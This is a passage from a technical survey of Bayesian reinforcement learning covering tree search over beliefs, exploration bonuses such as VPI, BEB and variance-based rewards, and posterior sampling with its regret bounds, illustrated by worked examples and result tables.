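where φ(s,a) is a list of features of the state and action, and W is a matrix that the algorithm adjusts after each simulation. Similar beliefs have similar weights, so each simulation improves the estimates for many histories at once.

The formula is linear in the weights, which limits its accuracy. In the two-option problem, the unknown option's value is linear in the belief, but the sure option's value is not. The sure option is worth 6, 7.53 and 9.6 when the probability that θ = 1 is 0, one half and 1, respectively. A straight line through the first and last values gives 7.8 at one half, which is the posterior mean of the optimal value and ranks the sure option first. BAFA fits the beliefs that its simulations visit, so it need not make this error, but no choice of W can match all three values.

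In practice, the gain from sharing values can outweigh this error. Guez, Heess and colleagues tested BAFA on a pendulum that an agent must swing up and balance without knowing its dynamics. In the standard version, planning over beliefs did only slightly better than simpler exploration. In a harder version, the reward for balancing is either 1 or −1 per step with equal probability, so the agent has to plan to find out which and then react. BAFA balanced the pendulum in over 80% of runs and BAMCP in about 35%. Posterior sampling and a version of BAFA without the belief weights almost never balanced it.

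BAMCP had to divide the pendulum's continuous positions and speeds into cells. In a second task, on a map with unknown heights, it did well with short planning horizons but had trouble with long ones, because dividing the height observations into cells made the tree enormous. *Planning to the Information Horizon of BAMDPs via Epistemic State Abstraction* (2022) proposes a different way to handle large belief spaces, by grouping similar beliefs before planning. This makes the problem smaller but loses some accuracy.

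### Polynomials computed in advance

Searching at every step delays each action. *An Analytic Solution to Discrete Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Poupart, Vlassis and colleagues, 2006) presents BEETLE, an algorithm that does most of its computation before the agent starts acting. BEETLE uses the fact that the value of any fixed plan with finitely many steps is a polynomial in the unknown transition probabilities, since each step multiplies by one of them.

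The earlier two-step problem, with an uncertain option and a sure 0.55, shows how this works. One plan is to try the uncertain option, repeat it after a success and take the sure option after a failure. If the success probability is p, this plan is worth

p + p × p + (1−p) × 0.55 = 0.55 + 0.45p + p²

Under Beta(1,1), the averages of p and p² are 1/2 and 1/3, so the plan is worth 1.108, as before. To value the same plan under any other belief, the planner only needs new averages of p and p². The optimal value under a belief is the highest average of any possible plan's polynomial.

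With more steps, the polynomials soon become too long. Each step back from the end can multiply the number of terms by the number of states, so five states and ten steps can give nearly ten million terms. BEETLE therefore approximates each polynomial with a combination of simpler ones from a fixed set. It also improves the values only at a sample of beliefs that a default or random policy reaches. Once the agent is running, it only has to update its counts and evaluate the stored polynomials.

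The approximation may be poor at beliefs outside the sample. Wang and colleagues had already raised this objection to methods that compute a policy in advance, because no compact approximation can be accurate everywhere. Tree search concentrates on the agent's current belief, but the agent must wait for the search before every action.

### Continuous actions and recent work

If states and actions are continuous, almost every simulated outcome is new, so an ordinary tree search almost never visits the same history twice. The usual remedy is progressive widening, which lets the number of branches at a node grow only slowly with the number of visits, so that most simulations follow an existing branch. Chen, Le and colleagues (2024) show in *Bayes Adaptive Monte Carlo Tree Search for Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* that this breaks root sampling. A simulation may end up in a state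 that is very unlikely under the θ it drew, so the θ values drawn by simulations that reach a node no longer represent the posterior there.

Chen and colleagues' algorithm goes back to updating the belief at every step, but with little computation. It trains several neural networks on recorded data, each as a possible model of the environment, and the belief is a list of their probabilities. The search samples outcomes from the mixture of networks weighted by these probabilities, and updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule. It also subtracts a penalty where the networks disagree, so it estimates a cautious value instead of Q*(s,b,a). Chen and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to within γ^d times the largest leaf error of the optimal value for this cautious problem, where d is the search depth. With γ = 0.99 and a depth of ten, about 90% of the leaf error could remain.

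The search runs during training, and another network learns to act from its results. On twelve simulated robot-control tasks, the average score was 80.3, against 76.5 for the best rival method tested on all of them. Chen and colleagues also tested the method on a simulated tokamak, a type of fusion reactor, where the agent had to make the plasma follow set targets. The average return was −71.0 for the method they started from, −28.0 after adding the belief updates and −20.6 after adding the search. Most of the improvement therefore came from tracking which model fits.

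Tree search is harder to replace when gathering information lowers an agent's return. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) studies problems in which the agent sees its reward only if it accepts a deduction from its return. Posterior sampling doesn't help in these problems, because an agent that acts as if it knew θ has no reason to accept the deduction. The paper's tree search was close to optimal on small problems, and on larger ones it outperformed a Q-learning agent with rules designed for the task.

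*Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* applies BAMCP to tasks such as visiting three places in a given order on a slippery 10 × 10 grid. Ordinary BAMCP completed this task only 7.8% of the time, because its search did not track which places the agent had already visited. Adding this progress to the state raised the success rate to 99.8%. A model-free method reached 99.5% but needed 125 training episodes instead of 75, so the advantage of planning over beliefs was faster learning.

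## Exploration bonuses and the value of information

Tree search simulates many possible futures before every action. It takes less computation to plan with the belief held fixed, as in the mean model, and add a term to account for the benefit of learning, which this planning leaves out. Some methods add the term to each action's value when choosing an action. Others add it to the rewards before planning, which also raises the value of earlier actions that lead to informative ones.

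### The value of perfect information

Dearden, Friedman and Russell (1998), in *Bayesian Q-learning*, measured what an agent would gain by learning the true value of a single action. The gain is zero unless the news would change the agent's choice. Let m(a) be the mean value of action a under the belief, a₁ the action with the highest mean and a₂ the runner-up. If the true value of a turned out to be q, the gain would be

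- m(a₂) − q if a is a₁ and q is below m(a₂), because the agent would switch to a₂
- q − m(a₁) if a is any other action and q is above m(a₁), because the agent would switch to a
- 0 otherwise.

The value of perfect information, VPI(a), is the average of this gain over the belief. The agent takes the action with the highest m(a) + VPI(a).

The 1998 method represents beliefs about action values directly, without a model. A year later, *Model based Bayesian Exploration* (Dearden, Friedman and Andre) applied the same rule to a belief about θ. Its agent draws several MDPs from the posterior, solves each one, and averages both the action values and the gains. The mean m(a) is then the posterior mean of optimal values. Used alone, this mean ranks the sure option first in the two-option problem.

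| Option | Value if θ = 1 | Value if θ = 0 | Mean | VPI | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | 10 | 5.4 | 7.7 | 1.1 | 8.8 |
| Sure | 9.6 | 6 | 7.8 | 0.85 | 8.65 |

The unknown option's VPI is half of 10 − 7.8, and the sure option's is half of 7.7 − 6. The rule picks the unknown option, which is correct, but partly by luck. It gives the sure option a bonus of 0.85 for information that taking it would not provide. It also treats the options' values as unrelated by comparing each possible value of one with the mean of the other. An agent that learned that the unknown option was worth 10 would know that θ = 1 and that the sure option was worth 9.6, so the real gain would be 0.4, not 2.2. With this correction, both options would have a VPI of 0.2, and the agent would take the sure one.

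The rule also makes the agent give up on the unknown option too early when the sure payment is higher. For a sure payment c between 0.5 and 0.909, the sums are 7.75 + 1.75c for the unknown option and 7 + 2.75c for the sure one, so the agent tries the unknown option only if c is below 0.75. At c = 0.8 it takes the sure option forever and earns 8, although trying the unknown option is worth 8.6. Dearden and colleagues acknowledge that their rule can leave some actions with too few trials, and suggest adding some randomness to guarantee convergence.

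They also note that VPI overestimates the value of trying an action once, because one try gives a single observation, not the action's true value. Counting only the next observation can underestimate the value of exploring. Suppose an agent must make one final choice between a sure 0.7 and an option with a Beta(1,1) belief. Learning the option's success probability exactly would be worth 0.045. One trial beforehand is worth nothing, because even a success raises the mean only to 0.67. Two trials are worth about 0.017, because two successes, which have probability 1/3, raise the mean to 0.75. Frazier and Powell, in *Paradoxes in learning and the marginal value of information*, study such cases, where additional observations do not always have diminishing returns. They find that with many identical alternatives and a limited number of tests, it is often better to ignore some alternatives completely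 than to test them all equally.

The 1998 paper's formula for VPI was wrong for the particular form of beliefs it used. Teacy, Chalkiadakis and colleagues (2012), in *Decentralized Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Online Agent Collaboration*, pointed out that adding the same constant to every action value changes the formula's result, even though the gain depends only on differences between those values. The result can also be negative. The corrected formula replaces the action's mean with the distance between that mean and the value at which the agent would switch.

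The maze score of 817.6 mentioned earlier came from the VPI rule. The same learner scored only 128.1 when it chose each action with a probability equal to its chance of being the best, so its high score depended mostly on the rule for choosing actions. In Dearden and colleagues' own tests on a six-state chain, a method with an exploration bonus collected about 2,344 in the first phase, against 1,875 for the better version of VPI, even though they call VPI "uniformly the best approach".

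### The Bayesian Exploration Bonus

Kolter and Ng (2009), in *Near-Bayesian Exploration in Polynomial Time*, proposed the Bayesian Exploration Bonus, or BEB, which is the method of that name in the BAMCP comparison. It assumes known rewards and Dirichlet beliefs about the transitions. At each step, the agent solves

Q̃(s,a) = r(s,a) + β/(1 + n(s,a)) + γ Σ_s′ P_b(s′ | s,a) max_a′ Q̃(s′,a′)

and takes the action with the highest value. Here n(s,a) is the sum of the Dirichlet counts, including those from the prior, and β is a constant that sets the size of the bonus. The belief b stays fixed throughout the calculation, so ordinary value iteration can solve it.

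The bonus shrinks like 1/n because the effect of a single observation does. One more observation changes the mean transition probabilities by at most 2/(1+n) in total. For the Dirichlet(2,1,5) belief used earlier, n is 8 and the limit is 0.22. A move to the first state would change the probabilities from 0.25, 0.125 and 0.625 to about 0.33, 0.11 and 0.56, a total change of 0.17. Since later belief updates cannot change the model by much, they cannot add much reward. Kolter and Ng prove that if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the agent plans H steps ahead, setting β = 2H² makes the bonus large enough to cover this extra reward. The agent's estimates are then never below the Bayes-optimal values. With probability at least 1 − δ, BEB is within ε of the Bayes-optimal policy on all but about

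(|S||A|H⁶/ε²) log(|S||A|/δ)

steps, up to a constant factor.

This number can be very large. Kolter and Ng tested BEB on a chain with five states, two actions and H = 6. With ε = 1, the factor in front of the logarithm is about 470,000, but the test lasted only 5,000 steps. The theorem requires β = 72, while the best value in the test was 2.5.

MBIE-EB, an earlier non-Bayesian method, uses a bonus of β/√n. After 100 observations, 1/√n is 0.1 and 1/(1+n) is about 0.01, so MBIE-EB explores far more than a method whose bonus shrinks like 1/(1+n). The likely error of an estimate shrinks like 1/√n, while the effect of the next observation on that estimate shrinks like 1/n. An agent needs the slower rate to be sure of finding the true optimal policy. Kolter and Ng prove this with a choice between an option that succeeds three times in four and a certain reward slightly below 0.75. If the bonus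 shrinks faster than 1/√n, then with probability above 0.15 an unlucky run makes the agent switch to the certain reward, and it never switches back.

The Bayes-optimal policy can make the same mistake, so the mistake doesn't count against BEB as an approximation to that policy. *A Greedy Approximation of Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Probably Optimistic Transition Model* (2013) makes the opposite criticism, that methods with guarantees for the true MDP explore too much despite having prior knowledge. An agent can also get near-Bayesian behaviour by making the transition probabilities optimistic and leaving the rewards unchanged. *Near-Optimal BRL using Optimistic Local Transitions* (2012) reports that this was more efficient than BEB on the chain when both used the constants from their theorems, and apparently less sensitive to tuning.

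### Variance-based rewards

BEB's bonus depends only on counts, so experience in one state never reduces it in another. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2012), in *Variance-Based Rewards for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, calculate the bonus from the posterior instead:

β_R σ_R(s,a) + β_P √(Σ_s′ σ_P(s′ | s,a)²)

Here σ_R and σ_P are the posterior standard deviations of the expected reward and of each transition probability, and the constants β_R and β_P set the size of the bonus. The bonus depends only on epistemic uncertainty, so the fair coin described earlier gets none. With independent Dirichlet beliefs, the bonus shrinks like 1/√n, much as in MBIE-EB. A version of the algorithm is also guaranteed, with high probability, to be near-optimal for the true MDP on all but a polynomial number of steps.

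In the two-option problem, the standard deviation of the unknown option's reward is 0.5. The agent therefore values the option at 0.5 + 0.5β_R and tries it if β_R is above 0.2. The bonus falls to zero after one try. With β_R = 0.818, the option's initial value is 0.909, which equals its per-step Gittins index, so the agent makes the Bayes-optimal choice whatever the sure payment is.

However, the same constant fails at other beliefs. If the probability that θ = 1 is 0.14, the total is 0.42, so the agent takes a sure 0.6 when the Bayes-optimal policy would try the uncertain option. If the probability is 0.9, the total is about 1.15, so the agent would give up a sure 1.1 for an option that cannot yield more than 1. The theorem's constant is larger still. For 95% confidence, β_R would be about 25, which adds a bonus of more than 12.

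Sorg and colleagues tested the method on Hunt the Wumpus, a game set in a 4 × 4 cave. The agent has one arrow and receives a reward of 1 for shooting the wumpus, a monster whose position it cannot see. It loses 0.01 for each step. A stench means that the wumpus is in a neighbouring square, and a breeze means that a pit is. The game ends if the agent walks into the wumpus or a pit. Every method had the correct prior, and the bonus sizes were tuned separately.

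| Method | Average reward per game |
|---|---|
| Variance-based bonus | 0.508 |
| Bonus proportional to 1/n | 0.293 |
| Bonus proportional to 1/√n | 0.291 |
| Mean model, no bonus | 0.266 |

A breeze in one square changes the probability of pits in several others. The variance-based bonus reflects this, but the count-based bonuses do not. When Sorg and colleagues made the 1/√n bonus large, the agent spent most of its time on safe actions, such as turning in circles, that gave it no information.

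### EUBRL

An additive bonus leaves an unreliable reward estimate in place and adds to it. In *EUBRL*, Jianfei Ma and Wee Sun Lee instead replace part of the estimate. Let E(s,a) be the epistemic uncertainty about a state-action pair, for example the posterior standard deviations of its reward and transition added together and multiplied by a constant η. Dividing by the largest possible uncertainty gives a weight P_U(s,a) between 0 and 1. The agent then plans in the mean model with the reward

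(1 − P_U(s,a)) r_b(s,a) + P_U(s,a) E(s,a)

where r_b is the posterior mean reward. A pair that the agent knows nothing about is worth exploring according to its uncertainty alone, and the estimated reward takes over as data arrive.

In the two-option problem, P_U is 1 for the unknown option, so its reward is 0.5η and its mean of 0.5 has no effect. The agent tries it if η is above 1.2. Ignoring the mean can be a mistake, for example if the unknown option paid either 0.7 or 0.9 with equal probability. Its standard deviation would be 0.1, and with η = 2 the agent would value it at 0.2 per step and take the sure 0.6 forever, even though the unknown option always pays more. An additive bonus could not cause this error, and a larger η would prevent it.

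Ma and Lee prove two guarantees, both relative to the optimal policy for the true MDP. The first concerns regret, the sum over time of the gap between the optimal value and the value of the agent's current policy. With S states and A actions, the regret after T steps is at most of order

√(SAT)/(1−γ)^1.5 + S²A/(1−γ)²

ignoring logarithmic factors. Once T exceeds S³A/(1−γ), no algorithm can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors. The second guarantee limits the number of steps on which the policy is more than ε below optimal, and it also has the best possible rate if ε is small. Both hold for independent Dirichlet beliefs about transitions combined with normal beliefs about rewards. Neither establishes that the agent is close to Bayes-optimal.

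The experiments include two small standard tasks, with average total rewards over 1,000 steps and 500 runs.

| Method | Chain | Loop |
|---|---|---|
| EUBRL | 3,473 | 395 |
| Variance-based bonus | 3,465 | not reported |
| BEB | 3,430 | 386 |
| Posterior sampling | 3,158 | 377 |
| Mean model, no bonus | 3,078 | 233 |

On the chain, EUBRL's lead of 8 over the variance-based bonus is smaller than the standard error of either score. Scores differ mainly between methods with a bonus and methods without one. The regret bound reaches its optimal rate on this task only after 5,000 steps, five times the length of the test.

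The methods' results differ more clearly on larger tasks. In DeepSea, an agent must cross a grid by choosing an action with a small penalty at almost every step, with no reward until the far corner. In the version with random transitions and rewards, a more exploratory setting of EUBRL solved every grid size in all 20 runs. Ma and Lee also designed LazyChain, where the agent starts in the middle of a chain with a reward at each end. Each move has a penalty of 1, and standing still has none. The smaller reward, at the left end, only offsets the penalties for getting there. EUBRL was again more reliable than the other methods, and it needed fewer steps when it shared one transition belief across all states.

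### Where bonuses go wrong

A variance-based bonus measures how uncertain an action's own result is, which can differ greatly from how useful that result would be to know. In the Wumpus game, the agent sometimes kept looking for pits after it had located the wumpus. This behavior would be reasonable if the agent's only goal were to learn the model. *Bayesian κ-Explorer for Minimax Model Estimation in MDPs* (2026) describes an agent designed for that goal, which plans in the mean model with a reward based entirely on posterior variance.

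An action can also be valuable for what it reveals about another action. Suppose the unknown option pays 1 or −20, and a third option, a tester, pays 0.01 if the unknown option is good and 0 if it is bad. The best plan is to use the tester once, which is worth about 7.2, against 6 for always taking the sure 0.6. But the tester's payment has a standard deviation of 0.005, so β_R would have to exceed 119 for the bonus to make the agent prefer it to the sure option. The bonus for the unknown option would then be over 1,200, and the agent would try that option first and risk losing 20, so no value of β_R makes it choose the tester. The VPI rule also fails, because its sum is 7.8 for the tester and 8.4 for the sure option.

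*Learning to Optimize via Information-Directed Sampling* (2014) addresses this problem by measuring how much the next observation would reveal about which action is optimal. By this measure, the tester and the unknown option each provide one bit, and the sure option provides none. The paper's examples show that this approach can greatly outperform posterior sampling and rules based on confidence bounds or one-step information values.

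A count-based bonus would choose the tester, since both untried options would get the same bonus and the tester has the higher mean. But such a bonus can also reward variety that teaches the agent nothing. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, describe a machine with an alarm that may ring one day and a display that shows random digits and colours according to a known rule. At the start, the agent can either find out whether the alarm will ever ring, which turns off the display, or keep the display on. They prove that an agent maximising a standard count-based bonus over 64 or more steps always keeps the display on. Their agent gets no reward except the bonus, so the result applies to the bonus itself and not to every algorithm that uses one.

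Bonuses also do not depend on when the agent can use what it learns. Suppose the unknown option again gives a reward of 1 or 0, but after trying it once, the agent cannot choose it again until k steps later. Trying it is then worth 5.9 + 2 × 0.9^k, which exceeds the sure option's 6 only if k is at most 28. The variance-based bonus is the same for every k, so an agent with β_R above 0.2 would try the option even if it then had to wait a thousand steps to choose it again.

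Lidayan and colleagues propose a form of bonus that cannot distort the optimal policy in this way. The designer chooses a bounded function φ of the history, called a potential, and the agent receives γφ(h′) − φ(h) when its history grows from h to h′. Over a lifetime, the discounted bonuses sum to −φ(h₀), where h₀ is the initial history. The agent's actions cannot change this sum, so the Bayes-optimal policy stays the same for any such φ.

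A good potential makes planning much easier. In the two-option problem, let φ be the Bayes-adaptive value of the current belief, which is 7.7 at the start and 10 or 6 once θ is known. The average bonus is 0.9 × 8 − 7.7 = −0.5 for the unknown option and 0.9 × 7.7 − 7.7 = −0.77 for the sure one. Adding the immediate rewards gives 0 and −0.17, so an agent that looks only one step ahead correctly chooses the unknown option. Calculating this φ requires solving the full problem, so designers have to use rougher potentials, such as the number of different states visited so far.

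## Acting on one model sampled from the posterior

A constant sets the size of an exploration bonus, and a value that works for one belief can fail for another. Posterior sampling has no such constant because it replaces the average over θ with a single random draw. The agent draws θ from its current belief, computes Q*_θ, and follows the optimal policy for that θ for one episode. It then updates its belief with what it observed and draws again. The idea comes from Thompson's 1933 paper on the two-option problem, and *A Bayesian Framework for Reinforcement Learning* (Strens, 2000) extended it to MDPs. An agent without a model can instead draw from a posterior over action values.

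Given the data, the drawn θ has the same distribution as the true one, so a policy is as likely to be optimal for the draw as for the true MDP. In the two-option problem, if the belief gives θ = 1 a probability of 0.14, the agent tries the unknown option after 14% of its draws. Exploration fades without a schedule because the draws become more similar as the belief narrows.

### How long to keep a draw

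Strens argued that an agent should keep the same sampled model for several steps, so that it can test a hypothesis by acting on it consistently. Suppose a corridor takes ten steps to cross, an episode lasts ten steps, and there is an even chance of a large prize at the far end. If there is no prize, the best plan is to stay near the entrance for a small reward. An agent that keeps one model for the whole episode reaches the far end in half of its episodes, while an agent that samples a new model at every step reaches it only about once in a thousand, because it turns back as soon as it draws the model without a prize.

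Keeping a draw can also lower the expected value. In the two-option problem, an agent that keeps each draw for ten steps has an expected value of about 6.03, against 7.55 if it redraws at every step. This is because, after drawing θ = 1, it keeps choosing the unknown option even when that option has given a reward of 0. If it keeps each draw for eleven steps or more, it does worse than an agent that acts on the mean model, which gets 6.

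In *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) study an agent that acts on each sampled model for an "effective horizon", a period long enough to cover nearly all the weight that discounting gives to the future. They prove that the agent's expected shortfall from the optimal value tends to zero if the true environment belongs to a countable class in which every environment has positive prior probability. In one of their examples, however, the agent never entirely stops making the same detour that reduces its reward, because it has to finish each plan it starts.

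Strens sampled a new model whenever the agent returned to the start and, in the 264-state maze, also every 24 steps. In the first 20,000 steps in that maze, posterior sampling collected a total reward of 750, about half the 1,508 collected by a planner that used observed frequencies and sometimes tried its least-used action. In the eighth block of 20,000 steps, posterior sampling collected 1,864 and the planner 1,856, both close to Strens's estimate of the optimum.

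### What a draw leaves out

If the agent in the two-option problem samples a new model at each step, it has an even chance each time of putting off the unknown option. This is the mixture of optimal policies discussed earlier. Its value is about 7.55, compared with 7.7 for the Bayes-optimal policy and 6 for the mean model's policy. The agent loses 0.17 with each step of delay, which is the difference between the two options' Bayes-adaptive values, and the expected losses from all possible delays add up to the 0.15 gap between this policy and the Bayes-optimal one.

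The agent delays because a draw reflects how likely an action is to be best, but not how much the agent stands to gain or lose by taking it. The agent tries the unknown option with probability one half whether the sure payment is 0.1 or 0.99. At 0.1 the unknown option is better even for a single step, and at 0.99 it is not worth trying when γ is 0.9. The discount factor does not affect the agent's choice in this problem either.

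### Bayesian regret

Most of the theory of posterior sampling concerns a different standard. Let θ come from the prior, and let the agent act for K episodes of H steps each, returning to a starting state after every episode. Write π_k for its policy in episode k, and let V be the expected undiscounted reward over one episode. The Bayesian regret is

BayesRegret(K) = E[ Σ_k ( V*_θ − V^π_k_θ ) ]

where the sum runs over the K episodes, and the expectation covers the prior, the observations and the agent's own draws.

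In the two-option problem, let each step be an episode. The Bayes-optimal policy loses 0.6 once if θ = 0 and nothing if θ = 1, so its expected total regret is 0.3. Posterior sampling takes the sure option once on average before trying the unknown one. This adds an average loss of 0.4 if θ = 1, which raises the expected total regret to 0.5. The mean model's policy loses 0.4 at every step if θ = 1, so its expected regret grows by 0.2 per step.

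Minimising Bayesian regret over a given number of episodes is the same as maximising expected total reward, because the agent cannot affect V*_θ. Regret bounds show only that regret grows slowly as data accumulate, usually up to a constant factor, and a policy can satisfy them while giving up a lot of reward at the start.

The two standards can even favour different policies. If the sure option pays 0.95, the Bayes-optimal policy for γ = 0.9 never tries the unknown option and loses 0.025 per step on average, indefinitely. Posterior sampling again has a total regret of only 0.5, but its discounted value is about 9.30, compared with 9.5 for the Bayes-optimal policy.

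### Bounds that hold on average over the prior

Strens gave no regret bound. Osband, Van Roy and Russo (2013), in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling*, proved the first one for MDPs. For any prior, with S states, A actions and rewards between 0 and 1, the Bayesian regret is at most of order S√(AH³K), ignoring logarithmic factors. They state in a footnote that the algorithm is neither Bayes-optimal nor a direct approximation of the Bayes-optimal policy.

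The proof starts from the fact that the draw θ_k and the true θ have the same distribution given the data. Their optimal values are therefore equal on average, so the expected regret in an episode is

E[ V^π_k_θ_k − V^π_k_θ ]

This is the amount by which the drawn model overestimates the value of the agent's policy. It doesn't depend on the unknown optimal policy, and because the agent runs π_k, it collects data on the transitions that affect this difference. At a belief of one half in the two-option problem, a draw of θ = 1 predicts a payment of 1 when the average is 0.5, and a draw of θ = 0 predicts the sure payment correctly, so the expected regret of that step is 0.25.

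Osband and colleagues compared the algorithm with UCRL2, which plans in the most favourable MDP consistent with its data. One test was RiverSwim, a chain of six states in which the agent must swim against a current to reach the larger reward. Over 10,000 steps, divided into 20-step episodes, posterior sampling had a regret of about 69 and UCRL2 about 1,260.

Osband and Van Roy (2016), in *Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?*, trace much of this gap to the way optimistic algorithms handle uncertainty. UCRL2 allows for a favourable error in every state and action at once. With 100 independent estimates, the errors would mostly cancel, and their sum would typically be about a tenth of that worst case. A single draw from the posterior reflects this cancellation. *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* had linked posterior sampling to optimism for bandits,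 and Osband and Van Roy prove a version for MDPs. If an optimistic algorithm has a regret bound f with a proof of the standard form, the Bayesian regret of posterior sampling is at most 2f + 2. They also reduce the 2013 bound by a factor of √S for independent Dirichlet beliefs, and conjecture that a further factor of √H could be removed.

Goo and Hong (2026), in *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether the unmodified algorithm achieves the best possible rate without such restrictions on the prior. They let the transition probabilities and rewards differ between the H steps of an episode, and prove that

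BayesRegret(K) ≤ C√(SAH³KβL) + CS²AH²βL

where C is a constant, L = 2 + log K and β is another logarithmic factor. No algorithm can guarantee a rate below √(SAH³K) for every prior, so the first term is optimal up to logarithms.

| Source | Prior | Rules within an episode | Bound | Best possible rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Osband and colleagues | Any | Same at every step | S√(AH³K) | √(SAH²K) |
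| Osband and Van Roy | Independent Dirichlet transitions | Same at every step | √(SAH³K) | √(SAH²K) |
| Goo and Hong | Any | May change between steps | √(SAH³K) | √(SAH³K) |

The last two bounds have the same form, but only the 2026 bound matches the best possible rate, because it covers problems whose rules can change between steps, where there is more to learn. The prior can also link any parameters to any others, as in the Wumpus game. The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, exact draws from the posterior and exact planning for each draw. The second term is larger until about S³AH episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. With ten states, two actions and ten steps per episode, that is 20,000 episodes.

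### The proof of the 2026 bound

The hard part is bounding the error in the predicted value of the next state. This error is (P_k − P)V_k, where P_k and V_k are the transition probabilities and optimal values in the drawn model, and P is the true transition probabilities. Standard inequalities bound the error of an average when the quantity being averaged is fixed in advance, but V_k depends on the same draw as P_k. Allowing for every possible V_k would loosen the bound by a factor of √S.

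Goo and Hong insert the observed frequencies P̂ between the two models:

(P_k − P)V_k = (P_k − P̂)V_k + (P̂ − P)V + (P̂ − P)(V_k − V)

In the second term, V is fixed once the true model is fixed, so the standard inequalities apply. The first term pairs the drawn model with its own values in the same way. The drawn model and the true model have the same posterior distribution, so they pass any test based on past data with the same probability. If the true model passes with high probability, the drawn model does too, which controls the first term without any assumption about the prior.

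Only the third term needs the factor of √S. Its size depends on the variance of V_k − V over the possible next states. Using the Bellman equation, Goo and Hong show that this variance, summed over an episode, is at most 2H times the sum of the prediction errors and the regret. It therefore shrinks as the agent learns, which keeps the √S out of the leading term. The same approach gives a bound of order d√(H³K) for MDPs with known rewards in which d unknown parameters at each step determine all the transition probabilities.

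### Regret in one particular MDP

Bayesian regret is an average over the prior, so it can be low even when regret is high in an unlikely MDP. If a group of MDPs has a prior probability of 1%, its average regret can be up to 100 times the Bayesian regret. *Towards instance-dependent regret optimality in Episodic MDPs with Posterior Sampling* (Boone, Kone and colleagues, 2026) reports that no one has yet proved a worst-case regret bound for the plain algorithm. Existing worst-case guarantees apply to modified versions, such as ones that combine several draws optimistically.

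Boone and colleagues study how regret grows in a single fixed MDP, where the best achievable growth is proportional to log K. They note that following the optimal policy for a sampled model may be a poor way to gather information. Their variant, π₀-PSRL, uses the sampled model only to decide when to explore. If the sampled model's optimal policy is also optimal under the observed frequencies, the agent exploits by following the best policy under those frequencies. Otherwise, it follows a fixed exploration policy π₀ for one episode. The algorithm also includes a small amount of forced exploration, which simplifies the proof.

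They prove that regret after K episodes, divided by log K, is eventually at most the reward lost in an exploration episode divided by the information the episode provides. This information measures how well the episode distinguishes the true MDP from the most similar alternative that looks identical under the optimal policy but has a different optimal policy. If an exploration episode loses 0.5 reward and provides 0.05 units of information, the ratio is 10, and the bound on regret grows by about 23 for each tenfold increase in episodes. The result requires a unique optimal policy and an exploration policy π₀ that can reach every state and action. A poorly chosen π₀ makes the ratio large, and how to adapt π₀ to the MDP is an open problem.

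### Continuous states

A robot's position and speed can take infinitely many values, so bounds that depend on S are useless. *Posterior Sampling Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes for Continuous Control* (Flynn, Watson and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the next state is an unknown function of the current state and action, plus normally distributed noise. The prior on this function is a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions under which similar inputs tend to give similar outputs. The paper's bound on Bayesian regret is of order H√(I_T T), where T = HK is the total number of steps and I_T is the expected information that the observations provide about the function.

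The noise can push the state arbitrarily far from the origin, and distant states could keep providing new information. I_T could then grow in proportion to T, and the bound would grow like HT, which is no better than assuming a constant loss at every step. Flynn and colleagues rule this out by working forward through an episode. The starting state is probably close to the origin, and a random function from the prior is probably bounded on that region, so the next state is probably not far away either. Repeating the argument shows that, with high probability, all visited states lie in a ball whose radius grows only logarithmically with T.

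Earlier bounds for Gaussian-process priors grew faster or required much smoother functions. The new bound assumes that the reward is known and bounded, and that an optimal policy is available for every sampled function. A real controller can usually only approximate that policy.

### Problems where sampling does badly

Posterior sampling only follows policies that are optimal for some θ, but the Bayes-optimal policy may not be optimal for any θ. Leike and colleagues give an example with n + 1 arms. The first arm always pays 1 − ε. One of the others pays 1 and the rest pay 0, but the agent does not know which one pays 1. With n = 100, ε = 0.05 and γ = 0.9, the Bayes-optimal policy plays the first arm forever, for a discounted value of 9.5. Posterior sampling never plays the first arm, because in every possible model some other arm pays 1. Even with a new draw at every step, it tries about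 fifty arms that pay 0 on average before finding the one that pays 1, so its discounted value is only about 1.0. Its total undiscounted reward overtakes that of the first arm only after about 990 steps.

Posterior sampling fails in the same way in the earlier example with the tester. The tester reveals whether the unknown option pays 1 or −20, but a decision maker who knew θ would never use it, so posterior sampling never does either. It learns the payoff only by trying the unknown option, and its value is about −1.5, compared with 7.2 for using the tester once and 6 for always taking the sure option. For the same reason, posterior sampling never listens in the tiger problem.

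In the episodic bounds, a mistake loses at most H in reward, because the agent returns to the start. Without resets, the effects of a single mistake can be permanent. Leike and colleagues therefore assume that the agent can recover from its mistakes when they prove that average regret per step tends to zero. Their result on the agent's value does not need this assumption, but it can hold even if the agent falls into a trap, because all actions there are equally bad and any of them counts as optimal.

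## Approximating the posterior over model parameters

Posterior sampling and tree search both need draws of θ from the belief. These are easy to get from Beta and Dirichlet beliefs, which are updated by counting, but for most other models the posterior has no closed form. Normalizing the product of prior and likelihood requires an integral over every possible θ, which may consist of the thousands of weights in a neural network. Sometimes the likelihood is also unavailable, because the model is a simulator that produces outcomes without giving their probabilities. Most methods for these cases replace the belief with a finite list of models θ_1, …, θ_m, each with a weight w_i, and plan as if the true model were on the list.

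### From a list of models to an action value

A planner can average any quantity over such a list. The estimate of the posterior mean of optimal values is

Σ_θ b(θ) Q*_θ(s,a) ≈ Σ_i w_i Q*_θ_i(s,a)

with every w_i equal to 1/m if the models are independent draws from the posterior. In the two-option problem, the unknown option's value is 10 or 5.4, with a standard deviation of 2.3. An average over five draws therefore typically misses the true mean of 7.7 by about 1, and an average over 100 draws by about 0.2. More draws do not turn this average into the Bayes-adaptive value. For that, the planner has to treat the list as its prior and plan over how future observations would change the weights.

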